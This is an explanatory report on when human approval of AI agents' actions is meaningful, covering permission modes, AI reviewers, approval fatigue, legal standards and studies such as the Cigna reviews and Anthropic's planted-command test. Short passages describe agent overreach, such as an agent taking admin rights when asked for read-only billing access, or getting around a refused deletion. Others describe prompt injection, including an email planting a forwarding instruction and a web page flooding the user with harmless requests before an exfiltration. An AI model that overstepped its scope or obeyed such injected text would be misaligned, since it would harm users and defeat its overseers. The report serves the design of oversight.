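# When human approval of AI agent actions is meaningful and when it becomes a formality

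## How AI agents ask for approval

Human approval of AI agent actions is a safeguard in which software shows a person what an AI agent is about to do and waits for a yes or a no. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps by using tools such as a command line, a mailbox or a browser. A chatbot asked about an overdue invoice writes an answer for its user to act on, while an agent can search the mailbox for the invoice, look up the payment record and send the customer a reminder. Each use of a tool is an action, whether the agent runs a command, opens a file or sends a message.

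### The approval request

An agent works in a loop. Its language model produces text, some of which calls a tool, for example to run a command or send a message. An ordinary program around the model reads the call, carries it out and returns the result, and the model then produces the next step. Because every action passes through this program, it can pause before any of them to request approval. It shows the proposed action to a person and runs it only if the person approves. Otherwise, the agent has to find another way or ask what the person wants instead.

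In ChatGPT, for instance, OpenAI uses a card that describes the app and the proposed action, with buttons to deny the action or allow it once. Users of Codex, the company's coding agent, can also approve a whole type of action. This reduces interruptions, but it also approves later actions that nobody has seen yet. In *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, an independent guide to Anthropic's coding agent, Soldani (2026) recommends that users who deny an action add a comment proposing a safer alternative, which is often the fastest way forward.

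Few people want to approve every action, so products let them choose in advance which actions need approval. A permission rule allows a kind of action, forbids it, or requires approval for it. Claude Code checks the rules that forbid first, then those that require approval, then those that allow, and applies the first one that matches. A ban on a group of commands therefore cannot have exceptions. Soldani's sample rules forbid the agent to read files that usually hold passwords and keys, and require it to ask before searching the web.

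Many approval requests arise when an agent needs to act outside its sandbox, an enclosed environment that limits which files, networks and systems it can touch. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains that Codex starts with network access off and that, on a user's own computer, the operating system typically confines it to the current workspace, the folder that holds the project. Codex can work inside that folder without asking, but it must ask for approval to go beyond it.

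Unlike either control, an instruction such as "never send anything without asking me" relies on the model to comply. It usually will, but nothing stops the message if it doesn't. Soldani calls an instruction a preference and a permission rule a control.

### One coding task, from instruction to release

Suppose a developer at a company that sells train tickets asks an agent to fix a bug that shows the wrong departure time to customers who book from another time zone. A person could have a say in at least five places between that request and the repaired website.

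An agent can first ask for approval when it has a plan. In Claude Code's plan mode, according to Anthropic's documentation of the product's permission settings, the agent reads files, runs commands to explore the code and writes a proposal, but ordinarily cannot edit the source code until the developer approves. For example, the agent might propose changing how the database stores every time of day when the developer only wanted the display corrected. Rejecting that plan takes a few minutes. A developer who approves a plan also chooses how the agent's work will be reviewed, which determines how many more approval requests will follow. One option is for an AI reviewer, a separate AI model, to allow or block the agent's actions in place of a person. Another is for the developer to approve each edit.

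The agent then runs individual commands to open files, change lines, run the tests and perhaps download a library for handling time zones. In Manual mode, Claude Code stops for approval before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) estimates that developers face dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day, which is enough to cause approval fatigue, the loss of attention that comes from answering many similar requests.

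When the tests pass, the developer can look at the finished diff, which shows the lines a change adds to or removes from the code. For developers who prefer to wait until this point, Claude Code has a setting that lets the agent edit files in the project folder freely so they can review the changes afterwards. The diff shows the parts of the change together, unlike a series of separate edits. But it can be incomplete. Soldani warns that the usual command for displaying a diff never shows the content of a newly created file, so a developer who reads nothing else may approve code without having seen it. A diff also doesn't record the commands the agent ran. If one of those commands had copied customer records to an outside server, the diff would be the same, and rejecting it would not undo the copying.

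Developers usually then submit the change as a pull request, a proposed set of code changes that others can review before it is merged into the main code. At many companies, a colleague reads it. Wang (2026), in *How the Claude Code team does code review*, describes a different arrangement at Anthropic. Automated tests, an AI code review and a separate security review run on every pull request, and any open finding from either review blocks the merge. A classifier, a model that sorts items into categories, then assigns the change a risk level that determines whether it needs approval from zero, one or two people. Changes to some parts of the code always require a person's approval. Under such a system, the corrected departure time might be merged without a person reading it, while a change to the ticket company's payment system might need approval from two people.

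After a change is merged, a company can still control its release with a deployment gate, a condition the change must meet before it reaches users, or reaches more of them. The Claude Code team releases a new feature first to Anthropic's employees, then to users who receive the latest version, and later to those on the slower, stable version. The feature's author and the engineer on duty watch for problems and can switch the feature off or restore the earlier code. A person could approve each expansion of the release, or let it proceed and step in only when something breaks.

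Other kinds of work have similar points where a person could give approval. For an email, a person could approve the agent's instructions about which messages to handle, its searches, the draft, and the sending. For a security alert, a warning that a computer or account may be under attack, a person could approve the investigation plan, each search of the records, the decision to close the case or pass it on, and any countermeasure, such as cutting a laptop off from the network.

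Some agents already work without someone starting each task. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2026), subscribers have been able since August to set ChatGPT Work, its general-purpose agent, to respond whenever a new Gmail message arrives. Actions that require approval wait until the user reviews them. The user may therefore see the request hours after the message arrived, without the context they would have if they had just typed an instruction.

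### What a wrong action can cost

How much an approval matters depends partly on the action's reversibility, which is how fully and easily someone can undo it. Claude Code keeps checkpoints that restore files after a bad edit, but Soldani notes that they cannot undo a sent message, a published page or code that the agent has already copied to a shared server.

Reach, which engineers often call the "blast radius", is how many people, systems or records an action can affect. An action can have a wide reach and still be easy to undo. For example, switching off a building's main fuse darkens far more than switching off a desk lamp, but both are easy to reverse.

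Anthropic drew on both properties to grade the harm in real Claude Code sessions on a scale from 0 to 10. Overwriting a temporary file on the user's own machine scored 0. Deleting rows from a production database, which holds a working service's live data, scored 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scored 10.

An action can also be harmful because nobody asked for it. The scope of a task is the actions the user has authorised and the objects the agent may act on. At Anthropic, an employee asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, and the agent chose a role that included this access but also gave full administrative control over the account. An AI reviewer caught the mismatch. For authorised cybersecurity work, OpenAI advises developers to check each sensitive action against the written scope before it runs, including the action's target, the identity the agent is using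 and the period when the work is allowed.

Sometimes an agent departs from its user's task because of prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material the agent reads to divert it. For example, an email that appears to ask about a delivery might contain a line telling the agent to forward the last ten invoices to a stranger. If the agent follows that instruction, the approval request may be the user's only chance to notice that something is wrong.

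### Default settings in late 2026

How many of these requests reach a person depends heavily on a product's default setting, and defaults have changed quickly. When Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* appeared in March 2026, the agent still needed approval for every file edit and command by default. Users had to select auto mode, which sends actions to an AI reviewer.

In August Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. In October it announced the same change for most Claude apps on those plans, which extends the practice well beyond programming. By November auto mode was the default on every plan for interactive use of Claude Code in a terminal or in the code editor VS Code.

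In auto mode, Claude Code still asks the user for approval when a permission rule explicitly requires it. It also goes back to asking the user if the reviewer blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. Organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the American health privacy law, start in Manual mode, as do runs that another program launches with nobody at the keyboard. In these unattended runs, Claude Code refuses any action that needs approval unless a rule or the launching program approves it.

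OpenAI has kept a person as the default reviewer. *权限*, the Chinese edition of OpenAI's permissions guide for its ChatGPT desktop app and Codex, recommends the "Ask for approval" setting for most tasks. Under this setting, the agent can read and edit files in the workspace and run routine commands, but it asks before using the internet or going beyond the workspace. To have an AI review requests instead, desktop users have to enable that option in the settings and then select it. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, this changes only the reviewer and leaves the sandbox as it was. "Full access", which also has to be enabled first, lets the agent edit any file on the computer and use the network without approval.

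Under both defaults, much of the agent's routine work runs before any person has looked at it. In Claude Code, an AI reviewer handles most approval requests in the user's place, and in Codex, the sandbox makes many requests unnecessary.

Other products offer a similar choice. OpenClaw, an agent that people run on their own machines, can ask a human first, ask an AI reviewer first and a human afterwards, or run commands without asking. Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, has developed an AI reviewer that can open the files a command uses before it decides. *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes user-set rules for OpenAI's always-on agents, called dots, and a separate check before the agents act.

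Users do not always keep the default setting. Anthropic reported before the August change took effect that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that bypasses all permission requests, so the more careful default did not protect those users. Anthropic has a commercial reason to prefer fewer interruptions. It reports that, among its business customers, developers who use auto mode produce about 25 per cent more pull requests. But it still advises people to review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that run a live service.

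Even a company that has automated most approvals wants people to make some of them. At which points between an instruction and its consequences should a person decide, and what makes that person's judgment meaningful?

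## What separates a real decision from a formality

An approval is meaningful if the person would probably have refused had the action been wrong, and if the refusal would have stopped it. It is a formality if the person would have approved either way. Because this test depends on what would have happened if the action had been wrong, an approval can be a formality even when the action was good.

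Suppose an agent that chases overdue invoices drafts a reminder to a customer who owes money, and its user approves it. If the customer had already paid but the approval request contained only the draft, the user would have seen the same text and still approved it. If the request had also included the payment record, the user might have refused.

Whether an approval is a real decision also depends on which errors the approver could catch. The same user would surely have stopped a reminder that was rude or addressed to the wrong company, so the click was a real check on the tone and the recipient, but a formality regarding the debt.

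A reviewer who refused every request would stop every wrong action without exercising any judgment, so describing a reviewer takes two rates. The detection rate is the share of harmful or mistaken actions the reviewer stops, and the false-block rate is the share of acceptable actions the reviewer wrongly stops. Someone who tosses a coin over each request has a rate of 50 per cent on both, so a refusal is no evidence that the action was wrong. The reviewer's judgment makes a difference only if the detection rate is higher than the false-block rate.

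### Five conditions for a meaningful approval

To refuse a wrong action that an agent proposes, the approver first needs information that distinguishes it from a right one. A developer who sees only "run the update script" cannot know that the script will also rewrite last year's bookings.

The approver must then be competent enough to recognise the problem. An accountant may spot a wrong tax code at a glance but see nothing odd in a command that makes a private folder public. Even an informed and competent approver needs time, because nobody can read past the first few lines of a long change in three seconds.

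A refusal also has to stop the action, so the approver needs authority. With AI agents, the refusal must also prevent the agent from getting the same result another way. For example, if a user refuses to let an agent delete a folder, the agent must not be able to write a short program that empties it instead.

Finally, the approver must be willing to refuse, even if refusing may delay a release or annoy a manager. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, point out that a duty to report every override can backfire, because people who doubt they could justify an override may let the system's output stand.

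If any one condition fails, a wrong action can get through. If each of the five conditions holds 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all five hold together only 59 per cent of the time.

Sterz and colleagues give a similar list of four things a person needs to reduce the risks of an AI system. Causal power, which corresponds to authority, is the ability to make a real difference to the system or its effects. Epistemic access is knowing enough about the situation, including what the system is doing and what an intervention would achieve. Self-control is the ability to choose a course of action and follow it through. Fitting intentions are intentions that suit the role. A reviewer who doesn't care about the risk, or who wants the harm to happen, is ineffective however well informed.

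They deliberately leave out competence because their other conditions already cover its two parts, knowing what to do and being able to do it. For approval requests, competence is still worth separating from information because the remedies differ. A better screen can supply a missing payment record, but it won't enable an accountant to read commands.

Time doesn't match any single item on their list, because time pressure can prevent a reviewer from understanding a warning and, in extreme cases, from pressing the button before the option disappears. Having too little to do can be as harmful as having too much. Their example is a person who oversees a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind would wander. They count this as a loss of self-control, so attention depends partly on how an employer designs the job. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight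 of AI* (2025) extends the point to intentions, adding that satisfying, motivating work may make people more likely to want to do it properly.

The four conditions describe what a reviewer is able and inclined to do, while the counterfactual test concerns the result. A reviewer who meets all four conditions will still miss some errors. Sterz and colleagues accept that effectiveness comes in degrees and call a person effective if they are effective enough for the setting, but they do not try to settle how much is enough. For an agent's actions, the answer should depend on how easily the actions can be reversed and how far their effects extend. A detection rate that is tolerable for calendar entries could be disastrous for a production database.

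### Hard cases

An approval record alone can't show whether review is a formality, even if the reviewer has approved a thousand requests in a row. If one request in a thousand is wrong on average, there is about a 37 per cent chance that all thousand were sound. In that case a perfect reviewer would have approved every one, and so would someone who approved them without reading them.

Planting errors among the actions sent for approval can help distinguish a real decision from a formality. If three are planted, a reviewer who approves without reading will miss them all. A reviewer who stops nine in ten wrong actions has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing the same, if the planted errors are independent and about as hard to spot as real ones.

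A security analyst might correctly refuse to close an alert, only for a script to close it at the end of the shift. The analyst's judgment was real, but the approval request gave the analyst no control over the outcome. Sterz and colleagues call such choices pseudo-options and give the example of a stop button that doesn't work. If a senior colleague had instead read the analyst's reasons and overruled the analyst, the colleague would be making the decision, and the test would apply to the colleague.

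Approval is also a formality when the approver cannot understand the command. Suppose an office manager has to approve a line of code that deletes temporary files, and changing one character would make it delete the client records. Even a conscientious manager with authority and plenty of time would approve either version, because they can't tell the two apart. Refusing every unfamiliar command would block the dangerous one, but also most of the useful ones. The manager can still make a real decision about whether maintenance should run during office hours, for example, but should pass the command itself to someone who can read it.

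Finally, suppose an agent closes security alerts overnight and an analyst signs off on the list in the morning. The analyst can reopen an alert, so signing may be a meaningful decision about whether it should stay closed. But it comes too late to be a meaningful approval of the closure itself, because an intruder would already have had all night to act. If the agent had sent emails instead, the analyst could not recall them. The morning review may still reveal a pattern of errors and lead to better rules for the next night.

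### Consent, interruption and blame

An approver decides whether an action should go ahead. Consent is permission from the person the action affects, who is often not the approver. An employee who approves an email containing a customer's medical details has not obtained the customer's consent. A customer can also consent to an action that no one reviews, such as a loan decision made by a computer alone.

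Being able to interrupt an agent is different from having to approve its actions. If nobody responds, an action that needs approval waits, while one that can only be interrupted continues, so the person has to notice the problem in time. A stop button may work well during an hour-long file transfer, but it is nearly useless for a single email, which is sent at once.

Some would say that even a purely formal sign-off is justified if the approver takes the blame afterwards. A name on record tells an injured customer whom to hold to account and makes it harder for the company to blame the computer. Signers may also read more carefully if they expect to have to explain themselves, an effect that Sterz and colleagues consider plausible.

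*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) gives reason to doubt that the blame will fall where it should. Elish studied several well-known accidents involving automated systems and the media coverage that followed. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a person with little control over an automated system absorbs the blame, which protects the system's reputation. An Observer column republished as Memex's *Moral crumple zones* places the operators of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in this position. During the 1979 accident, the operators had the authority to act, but a control-room light showed the electrical signal to a relief valve rather than the valve's actual position, so they believed the valve was shut when it was stuck open.

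Sterz and colleagues argue that a signature cannot create moral responsibility where a person lacks causal power, epistemic access or self-control. People in that position seem to sense this. In the experiment reported in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants oversaw a drone that crashed. Those without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. Feeling less responsible does not prove that someone is less responsible, but it gives reason to doubt that a compulsory signature will make people careful.

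In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) reviews 41 policy documents and argues that people cannot reliably perform the oversight such policies expect of them. He argues that the policies also create a false sense of security, which helps agencies adopt flawed algorithms and escape accountability for the results. A formal sign-off may thus be worse than none, because without it an agency would have to defend the algorithm itself. Green wants evidence that people can oversee a system before a policy relies on them to do so.

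Sterz and colleagues think giving up on oversight would go too far, because people have caught automated systems' errors in some studies. Green was writing about government algorithms, many of which produce predictions, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Nobody can check such a prediction when it is made, whereas a user can often see at once that an email is going to the wrong address. Green's demand for evidence applies to both cases.

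A company can be held to account without a formal signature. Hodge (2026) reports in *Companies responsible for decisions made by 'autonomous' AI, says ICO* that the ICO, the British data protection regulator, has warned companies that they remain responsible for protecting personal data when an AI system acts autonomously. If a signature is meant to assign responsibility within the company, it should come from someone who controls the conditions of the review. The manager who decided that one analyst would approve four hundred closures a shift would be a better signatory than the analyst.

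### Cigna's 1.2-second reviews

In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 payment requests over two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software called PxDx checked whether the diagnosis on a claim was one for which Cigna would pay for the procedure. If it wasn't, a Cigna doctor signed the denial, usually in a batch and without opening the patient's file. "We literally click and submit," one former Cigna doctor told the reporters.

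One of the patients, Nick van Terheyden, had a $350 blood test after his doctor suspected a vitamin D deficiency, which the test confirmed. Cigna refused to pay, saying the test was not medically necessary. The medical director who signed the denial letter had denied roughly 60,000 claims in one month. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal on appeal. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer read the medical record and found the test justified, and Cigna eventually paid.

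Here the wrong case did occur, and the first doctor signed anyway. One case cannot establish how often this happened, and other errors may never have come to light, since Cigna expected only 5 per cent of patients to appeal. But the reported procedure would explain why the doctor signed. The signers were doctors, so they were competent to judge the cases, and nothing in the reporting suggests that they lacked the authority to refuse. However, they had neither the file nor the time to read it. Cigna also sent them a monthly scorecard of how many cases they had cleared, which is unlikely to have encouraged them to slow down.

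Cigna called the story "riddled with factual errors". It said the software only matches codes, uses no AI, and covers about 50 low-cost tests and procedures. It automatically pays 94 per cent of the claims it checks. The check takes place after treatment, so no patient goes without care because of it, and a doctor whose claim fails can resubmit it with an updated code. Cigna also said its medical directors do review claims whose codes don't match.

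Most of this reply defends the rule, which doesn't show that the medical director's signature added anything. A list of accepted diagnoses may be a reasonable way to handle cheap tests, and a denial that a doctor can reverse with a corrected form does less harm than a final one. But Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team created the list, told ProPublica that no doctor or nurse reviewed the PxDx cases. If so, people made the real decision when they wrote the list, and the signatures were formalities.

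Patients have sued Cigna, partly because their insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. In its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), the US District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected Cigna's argument that its process met this requirement. The court held that the plan's wording plainly rules out letting an algorithm decide while a medical director merely "pushes the button". The judge also doubted that doctors spending 1.2 seconds a case could oversee the software at all.

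At that stage a court has to take the patients' allegations as true, so the ruling does not establish what Cigna's doctors did. The court also found that PxDx had not processed the insurance claims of three of the six patients, and it dismissed their legal claims about its use. In its 2025 answer to the complaint, Cigna denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". The parties were still gathering evidence when they filed their *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) in August, and the trial is set for November 2027.

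Doctors can also have little time even when they look at individual cases. A later ProPublica article, republished by the campaign group PNHP, described internal Cigna dashboards that listed four minutes for deciding whether to authorise a treatment in advance. A former medical director recalled colleagues objecting that they could not do a good job in that time.

### Where the law draws the line

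European law has had to define a real human decision because one of its protections applies only when there isn't one. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them, with exceptions for contracts, legal authorisation and explicit consent. Under the EU data protection authorities' 2018 guidelines, a company cannot avoid this rule just by having an employee click a button. The human involvement must be more than a token gesture, and it must come from someone who considers all the relevant data and has the authority and competence to change the decision.

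The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied this idea to Uber in April 2023. WageIndicator's *April 2023* recounts that Uber had accused drivers of fraud or other harmful activity and deactivated their accounts. According to Ropes & Gray's *Uber challenged over alleged use of automated decision making*, Uber said a specialist team had reviewed each case manually. The court looked at what the reviewers had done, not just whether a review team existed. It found that on the facts the reviews were only a symbolic act, as Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) records. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* notes that Uber had wrongly refused information to three of the claimants, while a fourth had not shown enough.

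Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, links Article 22 to an €825 million fine against Uber. Hennis (2026), in *Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp*, stresses that the duty applies whether a company develops a system or only deploys it. A business that buys an agent to screen its customers therefore cannot leave that duty to the seller.

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 makes this distinction in British law. It defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The provisions took effect on 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* explains that they replace a general prohibition with a more permissive system based on safeguards. People must be able to learn about a significant automated decision, contest it and obtain human intervention.

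The same Act has a looser test for the intelligence services, under which a decision counts as entirely automated only if the process gives no human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence it. If an official approved every case unread, the decisions would still not count as entirely automated, because the official could have rejected them.

For everyone else, the ICO has drafted a much stricter standard. Its *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) requires a person to review a decision before the company applies it, while it can still be changed. Spot checks are not enough, because the unchecked decisions have no human involvement. The draft also distinguishes between a computer making a decision and a computer applying a rule that a person has already set. For example, if a shop decides which payment cards to accept and its system rejects the others, the shop has made the decision.

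ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) refers to evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently. The final guidance was still forthcoming in mid-November, according to ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026).

These rules cover only some of what agents do. An agent that rejects job applicants or freezes a customer's bank account may well be making significant decisions about people, but an agent that corrects departure times on a ticket website is not.

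The EU AI Act approaches oversight through the system rather than the individual decision. Article 14 requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The table compares both articles and the ICO's draft with the five conditions.

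| Condition | Sterz and colleagues | ICO draft guidance | AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Epistemic access | Reviewer considers the relevant data | Reviewer can monitor the system and interpret its output |
| Competence | Spread across the conditions | Training in the system's logic, limits and risks | Competence, training and an understanding of the system's limits |
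| Time | Affects epistemic access, causal power and self-control | Review while the outcome can still change; no minimum length | No minimum length |
| Authority | Causal power | Discretion and authority to alter the decision | Power to disregard, override or stop the system |
| Willingness | Fitting intentions | Active involvement, not a token gesture | Awareness of the tendency to over-rely on the system |

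Both legal texts are most specific about authority, which an inspector can verify by looking at the controls. They are vaguer about whether a reviewer will have the time and the will to refuse. Cigna's doctors could have had every power in the authority row and still signed 300,000 denials. Sterz and colleagues also find that Article 14 is very concrete about a stop button but vague about what it means to understand a system. It also covers the system's output but not its input, though a reviewer may need both to spot an error.

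Article 14 does not apply yet. The high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026, but an amending regulation in force since 27 July postponed them, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* says the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as machinery.

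Whether an agent counts as high-risk under the Act depends on its intended use. An email agent sold for filtering job applications falls under the employment heading, while a coding agent that repairs a ticket website is normally not on the high-risk list. The Act's recitals exclude components used solely for cybersecurity from the critical infrastructure category, so an agent used only for security alerts would not fall under it.

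General-purpose agents are harder to classify. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), an agent counts as high-risk if its provider presents it as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising promotes them. A customer who adapts a general agent to a high-risk purpose can take on the provider's duties. The guidelines are not binding, and the Commission was taking comments until 23 June 2026, as Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) notes.

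Article 14 of the EU AI Act contains no general requirement that a person approve each action, even for a high-risk agent. A provider could comply by giving a trained person a clear view of the agent's work and a reliable way to stop it. If the agent rejects a job applicant, whether a person really considered that applicant still matters under Article 22 of the GDPR.

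## Why people stop reading approval requests

An approver with the knowledge, time and authority to refuse an agent's action can still stop paying attention. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners who use agents and surveyed 115. One interviewee had worried about permission requests at first, but the agent kept asking for similar things: "So after that, I stopped caring." In the survey, 33.6 per cent of respondents said they had become less careful over time, yet 70.1 per cent said they paid close attention to requests. Both figures are self-reported, and the researchers suspect that the share who had become less careful is higher than reported.

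The term "approval fatigue" covers several processes that contribute to this decline. Some take minutes and others take months, and a remedy for one may not help with another.

### Habituation, vigilance and rare errors

Habituation means responding less to something that keeps happening without consequence. An early large-scale study of browser warnings, *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013), analysed more than 25 million security warnings that Firefox and Chrome users met during ordinary browsing. When Chrome could not confirm a website's identity, the most common reason was that it did not recognise the organisation vouching for the site. Users ignored 82 per cent of the warnings about this problem, but only 57 per cent of the rarer warnings about expired certificates. They also clicked past the common warning faster, typically in 1.7 seconds rather than 2.7. The pattern fits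 habituation, although the researchers could not tell which warnings were false alarms.

Every harmless request to run the tests gives a developer more reason to expect the next request to be harmless.

Vigilance is the ability to keep watching for something that seldom happens. During the Second World War, British airborne radar observers hunting submarines missed more signals the longer they watched. The psychologist Norman Mackworth reproduced the problem in a laboratory and published his first results in 1948. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that accuracy fell by about 10 per cent after half an hour, then declined more slowly over the rest of a two-hour session.

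Mackworth also found that a half-hour break, a telephone call or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline, but urging people to concentrate had no effect. A memo reminding staff to read requests carefully may therefore achieve little. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), a review of the field, describes a continuing dispute about what declines. Observers may become worse at telling a signal from its background, more reluctant to report a doubtful one, or less likely to be looking at all.

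Many vigilance experiments use signals that disappear if nobody notices them, while an approval request stays on the screen until someone answers it. Their findings therefore apply most directly to a person who is watching a running agent and can stop it. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* draws the same distinction for radiologists and airport screeners, who can look at an image for as long as they like. They still miss things, because people tend to overlook what they rarely find.

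Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) showed in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* that even experts miss more targets when targets are rare. Over nine months, they slipped 100 test cases, half of them cancers, into a hospital's ordinary breast screening. Cancers still made up only about 1 per cent of all cases, and the 14 radiologists missed 30 per cent of the planted ones. Six of the radiologists later read all 100 cases in a laboratory session, where half were cancers, and missed 12 per cent. All six found the same seven of the 15 cancers that their practice had missed in daily work. The two settings also differed in other ways, but if anything the researchers would have expected more effort when the patients seemed real.

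Detection rates can fall much further when targets are even rarer. In *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014), people searched for illegal items in a game. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92 per cent of the items that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time, but only 27 per cent of those that appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time.

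One explanation, summarised by Cox (2026) in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, is that people demand stronger evidence before they report a rare target and give up the search sooner. Making them slow down does not necessarily help. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an earlier attempt to improve detection through seven changes to the task. Neither forcing slower answers nor having two people search together raised detection of rare targets. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and they also produced more false alarms.

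### Automation bias and the loss of skill

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) lists it alongside anchoring, in which people are more likely to agree with a recommendation if they see it before forming their own view. An approval request encourages both errors, because the agent has already chosen an action and often gives a fluent reason for it.

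Operators at Three Mile Island trusted a misleading valve light, although the light's design was also to blame for their mistake. Mitchell and colleagues cite research showing similar trust in today's agents. Experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Such trust can mislead people even on the first request of the day, so reducing the number of requests won't fix it.

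The slowest process is the loss of skill, which only practice can restore, whereas a short break can restore attention. In a 1983 article, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that the more an automated system can do, the less its human operator practises the work and follows what is going on, so the operator is least prepared when the system most needs help. She called this an irony of automation, and based it on analysis rather than an experiment. Her argument suggests that a developer who has not written database code for two years may approve an agent's database change that they would once have questioned.

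### Anthropic's test of 1,053 people

The most direct evidence on approval requests comes from a study that Anthropic published in August 2026. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor. The testers knew that they were in a coding study and that someone was evaluating them, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no harm.

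Only 143 of the 1,053 testers refused the command, a detection rate of 13.6 per cent. About 17 per cent of testers who saw it early in a session refused, compared with about 5 per cent of those who had already answered 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's AI reviewer blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

With this many testers, chance alone would move the overall figure by only about two percentage points either way. The fall from 17 to 5 per cent is harder to interpret because each tester saw only one dangerous command, so it compares different people rather than the same people over time. Testers who clicked quickly may also have been more likely to reach 50 prompts, which would explain some of the difference. Habituation or the rarity of dangerous commands after so many safe ones could explain the rest, but the study cannot separate these causes.

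The testers may have been less careful than developers are at work, because they were using a test environment with none of their own code or customers at risk. Akhawe and Felt describe similar problems in laboratory studies of browser warnings. In one, 46 per cent of participants said they had clicked through warnings because they felt safe in the laboratory or wanted to finish the task. In another, 53 per cent of all participants ignored a warning on a bank's website, but only 36 per cent of those using their own passwords did.

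Other features of the study may have made the task easier than real work. The planted command was clearly dangerous, whereas a real mistake may look like a sensible command. Dangerous commands are also probably rarer in ordinary use than one per session. The 13.6 per cent figure is therefore good evidence that many people approve without reading, but a poor estimate of how many bad actions developers catch on their own projects.

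Anthropic also doesn't report how often the testers refused ordinary commands. In real use, Claude Code users reject 3 per cent of permission prompts. If the testers rejected safe commands about as often, they were only slightly more likely to refuse the dangerous one late in a session, when 5 per cent did.

Anthropic published these results to explain why an AI reviewer would become the default in a product it sells. They still count as evidence, but an independent replication on developers' own projects would be stronger.

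The 97 per cent figure comes from real work, but like any approval record it doesn't show how many approvals were mistaken. Anthropic itself says that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. Users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude presents, which is more revealing because it shows that they don't accept everything the agent puts in front of them. Plans arrive less often than commands, and users can compare them with what they asked for. But users also reject plans because they would prefer another approach, so the 39 per cent doesn't measure how often they catch mistakes.

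*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity regard approval fatigue as a core weakness of asking for approval of each action. Google DeepMind expects attackers to cause it on purpose. For example, hidden instructions on a web page might lead an agent to ask for approval of dozens of harmless actions before asking to send out a customer list.

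### When people heed a warning

People ignore some warnings far more often than others. In the browser study, users clicked through 7.2 per cent of Firefox's malware warnings and 70.2 per cent of Chrome's warnings about a site's identity. The malware warnings were almost always right, but the identity warnings often appeared because a harmless website had misconfigured its security, so people had good reason to doubt them.

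Factors other than accuracy probably contributed to the gap. Firefox could remember that a user had accepted a site with an identity problem, whereas Chrome repeated the warning at every visit. The warnings also looked different, and the two browsers may have had different kinds of users.

Requiring more clicks to dismiss a browser warning seemed to do little to stop people from bypassing it. Chrome's malware warning took two clicks to bypass and Firefox's took one, yet Chrome users bypassed theirs about three times as often. Firefox's identity warning took three clicks, and 84 per cent of users who made the first two also made the third. Akhawe and Felt suggest that people decide once, when they see the warning, and that extra clicks seldom change their minds.

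People also exercised judgment in an experiment with AI agents. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, recruited people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and errands. In one group, 34 participants had to approve or deny each of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. They stopped about 60 per cent of the actions that went too far and about 6 per cent of those the task required.

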